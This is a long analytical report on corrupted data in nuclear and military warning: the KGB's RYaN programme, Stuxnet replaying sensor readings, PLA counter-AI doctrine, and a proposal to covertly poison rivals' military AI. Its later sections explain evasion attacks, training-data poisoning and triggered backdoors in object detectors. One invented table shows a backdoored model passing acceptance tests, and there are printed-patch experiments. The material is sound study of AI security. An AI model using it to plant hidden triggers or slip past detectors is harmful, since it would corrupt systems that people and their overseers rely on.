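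Some of these look silly in isolation, but a government preparing for nuclear war probably would do many of them. The United States had its own indicator project for the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. But governments also do most of these things for other reasons. *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986), from the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, proposed counting either an interruption or a marked increase in Western military travel to and from West Berlin as a possible sign of war. It also proposed counting Western intelligence services keeping to their usual routine when other events should have made them busier.

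A long list of indicators also produces false alarms simply because it is long. The Stasi could monitor 226 of the 292 indicators. If each of the 226 had a hypothetical 2% chance of looking abnormal in any month for some innocent reason, independently of the others, there would be four or five false warnings in an average month, and only about one month in a hundred would have none.

The KGB saw part of this problem. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records that a Soviet general, Lev Shapkin, warned against being deceived by the many Western measures that might look like preparations for an attack. Shapkin wanted to list only the measures that a surprise attack would require. But he pointed out that about a third of the West's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a real attack might set off few of the indicators.

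### How the reports became corrupted

The best evidence of what happened to the reports comes from the London station. Much of it probably comes from one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who secretly worked for Britain and defected in 1985.

Headquarters stated in its orders that the threat of war was growing, and then asked for evidence of it. From early 1983 it required a report every two weeks, even if there was nothing new. According to the Board, none of the London officers who worked on RYaN believed that an attack was near, but they sent alarming material because Moscow wanted it. Two of them complained to the head of the station that Moscow was mistaken, and suggested that the station's own reports might be partly to blame.

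In March 1984 the head of the station had an officer report on a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, a base in England, based on a story in a British newspaper. The report went to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance", a format the station had not used for more than three years. A junior officer sent another urgent cable after listening to the BBC. The station also reported a local campaign for blood donors, because blood drives were on the list, and headquarters praised it as especially interesting.

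The reports didn't convey the officers' doubts. KGB stations customarily left out their specific sources, so a reader in Moscow could see that London had found one of the indicators but not that it came from a newspaper. (An AI-written intelligence report can hide a weak source in the same way.) Headquarters then sent some of its own alarming assessments to London to encourage the officers. For example, it described a NATO document about improving crisis communications as a significant sign of preparations for a sudden attack. As Moscow became more worried, it demanded more reports, which gave it more to worry about, a pattern Gordievsky called a vicious circle.

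Bayes' rule shows how much the missing sources could matter. Suppose the odds that an attack is being prepared start at 1 in 1,000, and a sound report triples them (both numbers are invented). Five independent reports would raise the probability to about 20%. If all five came from the same newspaper story, the probability should rise only to 0.3%. If the officers would have sent the same reports whatever NATO was doing, it should not rise at all.

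By August 1984 the KGB was trying one sensible remedy, which was to withhold the list of indicators from field units and give them assignments derived from it. According to Wolf, this was partly for secrecy and partly to "avoid boilerplate language". An officer who doesn't know the expected answer will find it harder to supply. But the KGB's London residency had received its own list of tasks eighteen months earlier.

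Some of the misleading material came from the United States, though apparently not as an attempt to mislead RYaN. The FBI told the Board that US agencies running double agents had sometimes passed on material about military programmes that could be read as evidence of a planned pre-emptive attack. The Board complained that nobody had connected these operations with what the Soviet services were looking for.

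### Poisoned data without a poisoner

RYaN resembles data poisoning in that the people supplying the data corrupted it and those who received it treated it as sound. But the officers who corrupted it were trying to satisfy their superiors, not attack the system. Specialists chose the computer model's factors and weights, and it does not seem to have learned from examples, so a false report could change its inputs but not its rules. In that respect, the London cables were more like spoofed sensor readings than poisoned training data.

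It is also uncertain how much the cables affected the score. The Board writes that even innocuous public information ended up in the RYaN database, but nobody has shown that the blood-donor report changed the score. The evidence does support a feedback loop between people at headquarters and people at the stations.

A closer comparison is with a program that picks out missile launchers in photographs, and that its developers retrain on its own answers as if someone had checked them. If it mistakes fuel trucks for launchers, each round of training will reinforce the mistake, and its accuracy will look excellent when measured against those answers. KGB headquarters similarly valued reports that matched its list of signs, which rested on its belief that the West was preparing for war. There had been no nuclear attack against which anyone could check the signs.

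This comparison fails at one important point, because when a program is retrained on its own mistakes, there is nobody to ask about them. Someone in Moscow could have learned the truth by asking the London officers, who knew that their reports were weak, told their chief so, and often missed the fortnightly deadline.

### Did RYaN bring the Soviet Union close to war?

The argument about RYaN's importance centres on Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise held from 7 to 11 November 1983. Headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons at the end of an imaginary war in Europe. NATO ran the exercise every year, but the 1983 version tested new release procedures and simulated moving NATO forces from normal readiness through several stages to general alert.

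The Board thought that Soviet military leaders might have feared a real attack under cover of the exercise. Soviet forces moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. They grounded all aircraft except intelligence flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many as possible available for combat. Air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and Moscow asked its stations in Western Europe about increased readiness at US bases. The Board had little doubt that the worry was genuine, but found its depth "difficult to gauge" because US intelligence had seen no large-scale mobilisation. The CIA had concluded in December 1983 that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war, according to the National Security Archive.

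Miles, who worked from East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records, argues that the leadership never expected an attack and that RYaN was still a research project. A month before the exercise, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that the central decisions about it had not yet been made. The KGB did not set up a dedicated division until July 1984, and the list of indicators was not final until 1986. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, likewise concludes that RYaN was not operational in November 1983 and so could hardly have warned of an attack.

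The sceptics also have evidence about the exercise. The East German military knew the outline of its script beforehand, and a Stasi spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Politburo met on 15 and 24 November and dealt mainly with domestic matters, whereas it had held an emergency meeting in September after Soviet forces shot down the South Korean airliner. Miles adds that when Petrov dismissed the satellite alarm that same month, the General Staff accepted his judgement at once, which does not suggest that commanders were primed to expect an attack. He also dates the end of the Soviet alert to 9 November, the day the script reached nuclear use, when commanders who feared a real attack would have had the most reason to stay on alert. The Board says only that the alert ended by 11 November, when the exercise finished, which would make the timing much weaker evidence.

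Soviet officers who said they had never heard of Able Archer may have known it by another name. *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013) notes that they called it Autumn Forge, the name of the larger series of exercises it was part of. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, then a senior General Staff officer, did not remember Able Archer but named Autumn Forge among the exercises he had considered most dangerous. He also said, however, that nobody had considered war imminent. Gordievsky was not quite the only witness, since a Czechoslovak intelligence officer told the CIA that his KGB counterparts were obsessed with the parallel to 1941. According to the History News Network, the Soviet defence minister acknowledged in *Pravda* on 19 November that it was hard to tell a NATO exercise from an attack, though this public statement could also have been propaganda.

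The archives also have gaps. No RYaN report from November 1983 is available, and the KGB's own files remain largely closed. The East German records show an unfinished programme, but they may reflect the Stasi's work more than the KGB's. Schaefer and colleagues point out that the Stasi did not begin systematic RYaN reporting until 1985, years after the KGB.

The two sides may also be describing different computer systems. The model that scored Soviet strength was old by 1983, and the CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) mentions the KGB using a program several years old for an estimate in early 1981. The system Miles describes was meant to analyse a mass of incoming intelligence quickly enough to detect an attack, and its designers were still working on it. If these were different systems, the Board could be right that monthly scores were reaching the Politburo, and Miles could be right that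 no computer was ready to warn of an attack during Able Archer.

Miles has the better case on the main question. There is fairly strong evidence that Soviet air units took precautions, but very little that the political leaders considered striking first. The Board's conclusion was more cautious than many popular accounts that cite it.

### What remains if the sceptics are right

The reports were corrupted whether or not the Politburo believed them. Miles himself writes that Warsaw Pact services reported everything they picked up, including unsubstantiated rumours. Gordievsky recalled an urgent telegram, sent during the exercise, about an alert at US bases. Miles thinks KGB sources had most likely passed on rumours about the exercise and Gordievsky misread the result. If so, this was another case of weak information being given more weight as it moved through the system.

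The sceptics' evidence also suggests that the damage was limited partly because many of the people who might have acted on RYaN distrusted it. Markus Wolf, the East German foreign intelligence chief, called it a "burdensome waste of time". Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official in Moscow, noted that American computers had mistaken geese for missiles and saw no reason to trust Soviet ones more. Soviet officers also monitored NATO's nuclear communications independently of RYaN and believed they would recognise a real order to fire. The same faulty reports might have done more harm if officials had trusted the system more or had no other way to monitor their opponent.

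RYaN could have been dangerous even without triggering a war by itself. A leader who believed it would have expected an attack even if NATO had not changed what it was doing, and a false alarm is more convincing to people who already expect an attack. Better relations might not have corrected the error quickly. The KGB's *About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators* (1986), a monthly report on signs of a surprise attack, lists NATO's consultations after the Reykjavik summit between the US and Soviet leaders. The reports continued until at least April 1989, and the programme until late 1991.

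## Deliberately feeding an opponent false data: Stuxnet and China's counter-AI doctrine

KGB officers corrupted RYaN's data themselves, but states have also falsified each other's data on purpose. During the Vietnam War, the US Air Force placed sensors in the jungles of Laos to detect North Vietnamese supply convoys, and computers processed the signals to find targets for bombers. *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) calls the project mildly successful at best and "easily spoofed by the enemy on the ground". Popular histories describe soldiers playing recordings of truck engines near the microphones. The sensors worked properly, but the computers could not distinguish the recordings from real trucks.

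That deception needed no access to American equipment. Forty years later, the software known as Stuxnet falsified data inside the victim's own machines.

### How Stuxnet deceived the operators at Natanz

Stuxnet's makers designed it to damage the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. ABC News' *Cyber Superweapon Stuxnet Even Older Than Thought* (2013) traced the effort to George W. Bush's presidency and reported that Barack Obama "accelerated" it in 2009. Press reports usually name Israel as a partner, though neither the United States nor Israel has officially acknowledged a role. Stuxnet did not touch a warning or surveillance system, but it is the best-documented case of an attacker falsifying data that people in a nuclear programme relied on.

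A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas in a thin rotor at very high speed. Iran connected its centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades. The centrifuges were an old European design and often broke, so Iran built a protection system that closed valves around a failing machine and kept the rest of the cascade running. If the gas pressure then rose too far, another valve opened to release it. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains how an early version of Stuxnet turned this system against the plant.

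Small industrial computers called controllers read the sensors and operated the valves. Stuxnet inserted itself into a controller, between the sensors and the legitimate program. At the start of an attack, it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop to the control-room screens, any automatic alarms and the legitimate program. Meanwhile, Stuxnet closed valves so that gas could enter the centrifuges but not leave. The legitimate program kept running, but its commands had no effect.

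Separate devices operated the pressure-release valves, so the recording could not affect them. Langner thinks, but is not certain, that Stuxnet changed the calibration of these devices' sensors so that the sensors read any pressure as normal. *Stuxnet 0.5*, a paper by Symantec, the security company that identified the early version, confirms that Stuxnet replayed normal values to hide the attack.

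Stuxnet's false readings were spoofing rather than data poisoning, because no model was trained on them. The deception worked because the screens and alarms depended on the same controller. A pressure gauge with its own line to the control room would probably have exposed it, just as direct sensor feeds exposed the false warnings of 1979 and 1980.

The attackers also limited the damage to avoid suspicion. The code monitored the state of the centrifuges and stopped before they failed in large numbers. The code attacked only six of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). Langner thinks the attackers wanted to strain the rotors so that they would break early, perhaps weeks after an attack, and the failures would look like Iran's usual centrifuge problems. Schneier on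 Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013) quotes an estimate that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack. The attackers had to build a working cascade of their own and run it with real uranium gas.

### The later version, and the evidence of damage

In 2009 the attackers switched to a simpler method, which changed the speed of the rotors. The new version was programmed to raise the speed from the normal 63,000 revolutions a minute to 84,600 for fifteen minutes. About a month later, it would slow the rotors almost to a stop and speed them up again, over fifty minutes. A rotor vibrates as it passes through certain speeds, and each pass can break it.

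In this attack, the later version of Stuxnet suspended the normal control program. Because that program updated the speed readings, any display connected to the controller would have kept showing the last normal value. Rotors usually run at a constant speed, so an unchanging number would not have looked odd. Many accounts say the malware replayed recorded readings during this attack too, which Langner calls the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet.

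In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010), Albright, Brannan and Walrond looked for Stuxnet's effects in reports by international inspectors. Iran replaced about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 8,700 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Officials close to the inspectors put the usual failure rate at up to 10% a year, or about 220 machines in three months. Something unusual had therefore gone wrong, and Stuxnet is a reasonable explanation. But the machines may have been badly made, and Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the kinds of motor drive the code targeted. The plant's output of enriched uranium also rose during the same months. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted only that software had caused problems in "a limited number" of centrifuges. Langner still considered the outcome unclear in 2013.

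The breakage also came after the switch to the later version, so it is evidence, if anything, for the attack that left old numbers on the screen. There is little public evidence that the 21-second recording ever concealed real damage.

Both versions required detailed knowledge of the plant, and such knowledge goes out of date. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in each cascade, and Langner writes that this would have made the pressure attack useless. An attacker who had planted similar code in a missile force might not learn of such a change until the code failed.

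The deception lasted for years. Symantec found that the early version was in development by November 2005. Someone submitted a sample to a public virus-checking service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. In 2010, a small Belarusian company discovered the later version, which was much easier to notice because it spread by itself and used rare flaws in Windows. The later version still contained the old code, and Langner thinks the early version might otherwise have stayed hidden for good. If so, the public record probably over-represents careless operations, and it can't show how often states have corrupted each other's data without the victim noticing.

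### The Syrian radars in 2007

The evidence for a similar deception in Syria is much weaker. Israeli aircraft bombed a suspected nuclear reactor there on 6 September 2007, and Syrian air defences did not stop them. Israel acknowledged the raid in 2018, and it probably interfered with the radars somehow. Press reports in the weeks after the raid claimed that Israel had also entered the air-defence network and controlled what its operators saw, much as the attackers did at Natanz. The most notable reports, in the trade magazine *Aviation Week*, relied largely on unnamed sources. Nobody has published code or records that would confirm the claim, and ordinary jamming could explain the same result.

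### Chinese writing on counter-AI warfare

The Chinese military has written openly about deceiving an opponent's AI. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* draws on *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and on studies by PLA researchers. These writers divide an opponent's AI into three parts and propose ways to attack each.

| Part of the opponent's AI | Proposed attacks |
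|---|---|
| Data | Insert junk or corrupted examples; change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, or imitate another vehicle's signals |
| Algorithms | Present inputs that exploit a model's weak points; manoeuvre in ways it has not learned to expect |
| Computing power | Destroy data centres and communication links; flood the battlefield with electromagnetic noise to waste the opponent's processing capacity |

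*PLA Daily* argued that attacking all three at once would be the most reliable method. A 2024 study by PLA researchers also lists polluting data and inserting backdoors. These writings show what Chinese officers are discussing and, to some extent, practising, but they don't show that China has poisoned any foreign military model.

*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) uses the same three-part division and credits it to American research from 2020, so the division isn't specifically Chinese. Experts consulted for the study thought the most likely attacks on NATO's military AI were blinding surveillance sensors, confusing algorithms with misinformation, damaging undersea cables and spying on suppliers' laboratories. Poisoning training data was a recognised danger but was not among them. The experts also rated people as more vulnerable than data,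 algorithms or computers.

The best Chinese example is an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. The Blue Force fired on what its sensors and AI-assisted targeting had identified as the Red Force's artillery. Many of the targets were decoy guns that imitated the signatures of real units. By firing at them, Blue revealed where its own guns were. When the controllers stopped the exercise, Red had destroyed more than half of Blue's firing units.

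Defense One gives no date for the exercise, and its account relies heavily on the winning commander's explanation. It is also unclear how much the AI contributed to Blue's defeat, since good decoys might have fooled human analysts too. Other reports suggest that such training is fairly common. In August 2023, a PLA drone regiment practised telling real targets from fake ones. Chinese companies sell inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts, and similar decoys can protect nuclear missile launchers.

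The PLA also worries about its own systems. *PLA Daily* has warned that commanders may become dependent on technology and amplify biases in a model's training data. It proposes putting deceptions into simulations so that officers practise spotting bad advice and overruling it. Instructors can then see when an officer overrides a faulty algorithm and ask why. Recent guidance also requires units to track data from collection onwards, which would give them a record of where it came from and who has changed it, a form of data provenance.

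This training should reduce automation bias, though it could also teach officers to dismiss correct advice from a machine. Whether it improves their judgment or only makes them more suspicious depends on how often the simulated advice is sound, because officers will learn to expect tricks if nearly every exercise contains one.

Defense One describes plans for conventional battles and reports no plan to deceive nuclear warning systems. The methods could still affect nuclear forces, because the same satellites, radars and analysis centres may serve both conventional and nuclear forces.

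### An American case for covert poisoning

Some American officers want the United States to use similar methods. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argued for secretly poisoning the training data of military AI in rival countries, namely China and Russia. The poisoning could begin in peacetime and would count under US law as covert action, an operation abroad in which the government hides its role. The president must formally approve such operations, and Congress must be notified.

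Conti focuses on poisoning the models a rival uses for reconnaissance and targeting, which might then learn to misidentify American vehicles. Conti considers a compromised engineer on the rival's side the most effective way to do this, but also the hardest and riskiest. Conti claims only that a poisoned model would be more likely to make mistakes, not that it would fail on demand. The rival might also lose confidence in its AI and go back to slower human analysis, which Conti counts as a benefit.

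The article concedes several risks. Rivals could do the same to the United States, whose military relies partly on open-source, commercial and foreign data. A rival might keep using a corrupted system anyway, then blame Washington if the system killed civilians. Such operations could also weaken trust in AI worldwide. Conti thinks protecting American troops justifies these risks, provided there is legal and ethical oversight.

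The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* examines whether poisoning Chinese data would break the international law rule against intervening in another state's affairs. The central legal question is what the United States would intend to achieve, since neither the act of corrupting the data nor the kind of data involved settles the matter.

Conti does not discuss nuclear weapons, where the case for poisoning is much weaker. The United States would gain in a conventional battle if a rival's model failed to recognise its aircraft, but in a nuclear crisis it would usually want the rival to see correctly that no attack was coming. Conti suggests designing triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations, but the attacker does not control where the rival uses the model. Developers often adapt one model for several jobs, so a backdoor meant for a battlefield drone could end up in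 software that monitors bomber bases.

By November 2026, the subject was being discussed outside military law journals. In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue that the growing use of AI to analyse large amounts of data makes data corruption a viable military strategy. They note that the US military used its Maven Smart System for targeting decisions in the war with Iran, and that Russia, China and Israel are adopting comparable systems. Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target US bases. Bresnick and Probasco also warn that if armed forces rely on commercial models, an attacker may try to harm them by corrupting data that civilians also depend on.

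### When a conventional intrusion looks like nuclear preparation

Such operations are more dangerous when conventional and nuclear forces rely on the same systems, a problem known as entanglement. James Acton, a nuclear security expert quoted in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that in a war between the United States and China or Russia, both sides would have strong incentives to attack the command and sensor systems that support conventional operations. Attacks on shared systems would also degrade nuclear command, even if nobody intended it. The victim might then conclude that the attacker was preparing a nuclear strike.

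The same article describes how entanglement has grown. US launch warning once relied on a few satellites with little role in conventional war, but now many sensors supply large processing centres that handle both launch warning and conventional missions. Falsifying one sensor's data has become less useful because software can compare it with data from the others and discard it. The processing centres are now the more attractive place to insert false data.

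An intruder's motives are hard to establish, because a spy who wants to copy a database of missile sites may need the same access as a saboteur who wants to change it. The later version of Stuxnet, for example, was built to damage centrifuges, but Langner points out that its ability to spread could also have helped its makers find secret nuclear sites.

Suppose that during a conventional war, a state thinks there is a 1% chance that its rival is preparing a nuclear first strike (the numbers are invented). It also thinks there is a 90% chance that a rival planning one would break into its main analysis centre. It then discovers an intruder and uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate.

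| What the centre does | Chance that a rival with no nuclear plan would break in | Chance of a planned nuclear strike after the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Serves nuclear forces only | 3% | 23% |
| Serves nuclear and conventional forces | 30% | 3% |

On these figures, an intrusion into a shared centre is less alarming, because winning the conventional war is a plausible motive for it. But this doesn't refute Acton, because sharing also makes such intrusions ten times as common among rivals with no nuclear plan, and any of them could damage the nuclear system by accident. A frightened government may also underestimate how likely a conventional motive is.

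*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that separating the two systems makes inadvertent escalation less likely but can make a deliberate attack more tempting, because the attacker can be surer which network it is hitting. The article's safest design combines separation with many small centres and several routes between them, but it is also the most expensive and least efficient.

### Why secret corruption cannot deter

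A state deters an opponent by making it aware of the consequences of an attack. It can show a missile in a parade without making the missile less useful, but if it revealed that it had poisoned a rival's model, the rival would retrain the model or stop using it. Langner makes a similar point about the early version of Stuxnet, whose methods would have been "unusable as a deterrent display" if they had stayed secret.

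Secretly corrupting an opponent's data can embolden the opponent, as undetected decoys can. If the United States had secretly poisoned a Chinese model for finding American ships, Chinese leaders would still judge their chances by the model's good test results. American leaders would know the model was poisoned, so both sides would have reason to expect victory, and the Americans might be less willing to compromise.

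The same problem would be worse with nuclear forces. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* cites war-game research suggesting that the overconfidence produced by a secret cyber advantage is especially dangerous when the advantage threatens a rival's ability to retaliate. A leader who believed that hidden code would disable most of the rival's missiles might consider striking first. The rival would not know about the code and so would see no reason to back down. The code might also have stopped working, as Iran's changes at Natanz suggest.

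A government can advertise a general ability without revealing a particular operation. Chinese military newspapers and American law journals already do this to some extent, whether or not anyone intends it as a threat. Kunertova recommends that NATO make its sensitive AI systems hard for opponents to understand while showing that they are resilient. This may discourage some attacks. But a general warning that a rival's AI might be corrupted mainly gives the rival a reason to distrust its own data. It is a poor deterrent because the rival can't learn from it what would happen if it attacked.

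### What happens after a discovery

*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* warns that operators who discover even a small manipulation may distrust everything in the network, especially if they don't understand how its algorithms work.

An attack like the one at Natanz would particularly damage trust because it makes a dangerous situation look normal. Suppose a state sees a 10% chance that its rival is preparing to attack, and then receives satellite pictures of quiet bases (these numbers are also invented). It would receive such pictures 95% of the time if the rival was not preparing, and 5% of the time if it was. The pictures therefore lower its estimate to about 0.6%. Now suppose the state has found an intruder and thinks it equally likely that the pictures are genuine or that someone is replaying old ones. The pictures then lower its estimate only to about 6%, which is ten times as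 high, even if every picture is genuine.

Tabletop exercises give some idea of how officials might react to possible data poisoning. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes exercises in which policy specialists and AI researchers played national security advisers in a crisis among four fictional countries. The players repeatedly asked how they could know that nobody had poisoned their data. They worried most when leaders relied on a single system that merged many sources. Some feared that leaders would distrust the system when it was right and trust it when it was wrong.

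Players suggested going back to the last data set they could trust, but were not sure that this was technically possible. They would need to know when the corruption began, and the early version of Stuxnet went unrecognised for years. Some players were still willing to keep the AI systems running during the crisis to measure their accuracy, but not to rely on them. The players trusted human sources more than machines, though several warned that they might be overrating the humans. The exercise shows that experts had no agreed procedure for a suspected poisoning, although one exercise with invented countries can't predict what a real government would do.

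The effects of an intrusion can also be hard to distinguish from an ordinary fault, and Kunertova notes that this becomes harder as AI systems grow more complex. Iran had experienced so many centrifuge failures that deliberate damage could pass as bad engineering. After Stuxnet was discovered, any fault could look like sabotage. In mid-November 2010, Iran temporarily stopped enrichment after unexplained fluctuations at the plant. Albright and colleagues could not tell whether it was repairing damage or trying to remove the software. Engineers can close an enrichment plant for a few days while they investigate, but a nuclear-armed state can't safely switch off its warning system in a crisis.

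### Does doubt make leaders more cautious?

Some evidence suggests that doubt has a calming effect. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* reports that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially when they suspected a cyber vulnerability. The cases of 1979, 1980 and 1983, when officers questioned the warnings, would support that view.

Iran's response to Stuxnet was also restrained, at least in public. Its officials played down the damage, and the plant continued to enrich uranium. Albright and colleagues warned that hostile countries might feel justified in retaliating against American power grids or other infrastructure. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to lose and faced no immediate threat of invasion, so its restraint is weak evidence of how a state would react if it found an intruder in its missile forces during a war.

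A former senior US official in the exercise run by Wehsener and colleagues took the opposite view: "Stability comes from confidence, uncertainty decreases stability". The disagreement is partly about whose uncertainty matters. An attacker that can't be sure its hidden code will work has less reason to risk a first strike, so its doubt is probably stabilising. The effect of a defender's doubt is harder to judge, because it can make the defender question an alarm, but also question evidence that no attack is coming or that its own forces would survive one.

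Doubt can also change how a state deploys its weapons. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* suggests that governments which fear losing control of their forces may put more of them on alert or give local commanders advance authority to fire. Leaders might take these steps to make sure they could retaliate, but both would increase the risk of an accidental launch.

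## Experiments on fooling AI that reads satellite images

Conti's proposal and the PLA writings assume that an opponent can make a trained model misread a vehicle. Researchers have tested this on overhead images since at least 2018. They mostly use public models and targets such as parked cars, because armed forces keep their own models and labelled pictures of missile launchers secret. The results are therefore better evidence of which attacks can work than of how often they would work against a real intelligence agency.

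### How a detector learns

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "truck" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The user sets a threshold, often 0.5, and ignores any box that scores lower. To train the detector, developers collect images x₁ to xₙ on which people have marked the correct boxes and labels, y₁ to yₙ. The model contains millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. Training looks for

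the θ that minimises (1/n) × [L(f(x₁, θ), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ, θ), yₙ)]

where f(x, θ) is the model's answer for image x, and L, the loss, is a number that grows as the answer departs from the correct one. The computer calculates how a slight change in each parameter would alter the average loss, adjusts them all in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times.

This procedure rewards any feature that lowers the loss, even if the feature isn't part of the object. A launcher detector might rely partly on the concrete pads where launchers usually stand. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which summarises a research programme run by the US intelligence agencies, gives the example of a model that always associates cows with grass. It calls such accidental weaknesses "natural trojans" because an attacker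 may be able to exploit them in the same way as deliberately planted ones.

### Evasion: changing what the model sees

In an evasion attack the parameters stay as they are, and the attacker searches for a change d to the image:

the d that maximises L(f(x + d, θ), y), within set limits

The attacker may be limited to changing each pixel by a barely visible amount at most, or to changing only the pixels inside a patch that a printer can reproduce. The attacker can use the developer's training method, but calculates how each pixel, rather than each parameter, affects the loss.

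Tiny changes to many pixels can have a large effect because they add up. As an invented example, suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker changes every pixel by 1% of its range. If every change pushes the score down, the total effect is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, enough to turn a detection made with certainty into no detection. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.01. Real detectors are more complicated, but they often respond to small changes to a given image in roughly the same way. A model that passes every test with random noise can therefore still fail against a pattern designed to fool it.

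### Poisoning: changing what the model learns

In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters a share ρ of the training examples and leaves the training to the victim, who then unknowingly looks for

the θ that minimises (1 − ρ) × (average loss on sound examples) + ρ × (average loss on altered examples)

Poisoning is harder than evasion because the attacker can't set the model's parameters directly. The attacker has to choose altered examples so that a model someone else trains on them will make the desired errors.

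A backdoor simplifies the task by tying the errors to a trigger. *DETOUR* (2026), a paper on backdoors in object detectors, writes an altered image as

x′ = x × (1 − m) + t × m

where t is a picture of the trigger, and m equals 1 where the trigger goes and 0 everywhere else. The trigger replaces the pixels in one small area, and the rest of the image stays the same. The attacker also changes the label, for example from "launcher" to "truck". Because the trigger never appears in the sound examples, the model can keep the loss low on both groups at once by learning a separate answer for images that contain it.

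The next table gives invented results for two models that a buyer tests on 10,000 images of vehicles.

| Images | Sound model: correct | Backdoored model: correct |
|---|---|---|
| 9,800 other vehicles | 9,310 (95%) | 9,310 (95%) |
| 200 launchers without the trigger | 180 (90%) | 178 (89%) |
| Whole test set | 9,490 (94.9%) | 9,488 (94.9%) |
| 200 launchers with the trigger, not in the test set | 180 (90%) | 6 (3%) |

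The buyer would have no reason to prefer one model to the other. Even crude poisoning without a trigger can escape notice if the target is rare. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) points out that overall accuracy cannot fall by more than the targeted class's share of the data. Launchers make up 2% of this test set, so a model that missed every launcher would still score 93.1%. Reporting the launcher results separately would reveal that failure but not the backdoor.

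Besides mislabelling objects, a triggered detector may fail to report them or may report "ghosts" where there is nothing, according to *ODPure* (2026). A rival could hide a deployment by making the detector miss or mislabel objects, or fake one by making it report ghosts.

### Stealing the data or a copy of the model

*The emerging AI battlespace* (Jingjie He, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) sorts attacks on satellite-image analysis into data poisoning, model evasion, data inference and model extraction. Poisoning and evasion produce false answers. In data inference, the attacker works out what the training data contained. This might reveal which of a country's vehicles a rival's model has learned to recognise. In model extraction, the attacker sends a model many images, records its answers and trains a copy on them.

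Either kind of theft gives the attacker a copy of the model on which to design and test patterns that fool it in private, though the theft itself doesn't falsify anything. Extraction is a more realistic danger for commercial services that accept images from customers than for a classified model on a sealed network.

### Printed patterns photographed from above

Early researchers pasted their patterns into stored images. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, were among the first to print theirs and photograph them from the air. They further trained YOLOv3, a widely used detector, on about 20,000 overhead images of cars. They then used a computer to adjust a coloured pattern until the detector's highest score fell as far as possible, with penalties for unprintable colours and abrupt colour changes. They printed the pattern on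 paper measuring 1.19 by 0.84 metres, placed it on car roofs, and filmed the cars from the tenth floor of a building and from a drone at 60 metres.

In the published examples, cars without the pattern scored above 0.9. Two cars with it in a car park scored 0.32 and 0.40, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would have missed them. On a side street, the roof patterns cut average scores to between 20% and 34% of their original level. In the car park, the range was wider, from 21% to 75%. With a pattern made for each place, a white car kept 29% of its score in the sunlit street but 75% in the sunlit car park. If its score started at 0.9, a detector with the same threshold would still have found it in the car park.

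Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, ran a similar test on a computer with the same type of detector. They measured average precision, which reflects both missed and false detections and is 100% for a perfect detector. It fell from 56% to 6% when they pasted an optimised pattern onto the roofs. A random pattern cut it to 20%, about seven-tenths of the same loss. Woo and Lee attribute the damage mainly to the optimised patterns. Their confidence scores, which fell by 73% with the optimised pattern and 29% with the random one, fit that explanation better than their precision figures do. The outdoor results they print come from Du and colleagues, not from a second physical test.

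Researchers disagree about whether it is better to alter the vehicle or the ground around it. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, changed only the surroundings and reported a strong effect on several detectors. The Debrief's *Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning for Remote Sensing Expose AI's "Blind Spot"* describes later tests in which changes to the background did more harm than changes to the object. Shaohui Mei led those tests and co-authored the earlier paper, so the two findings are not fully independent. Du and colleagues found that in computer tests, patterned strips laid around a car worked better than patterns on its roof, but outdoors they worked worse. Woo and Lee's explanation seems reasonable. They suggest that a roof pattern moves with the car, while strips on the ground lose their exact position relative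 to it as the view changes.

### Backdoors in overhead images

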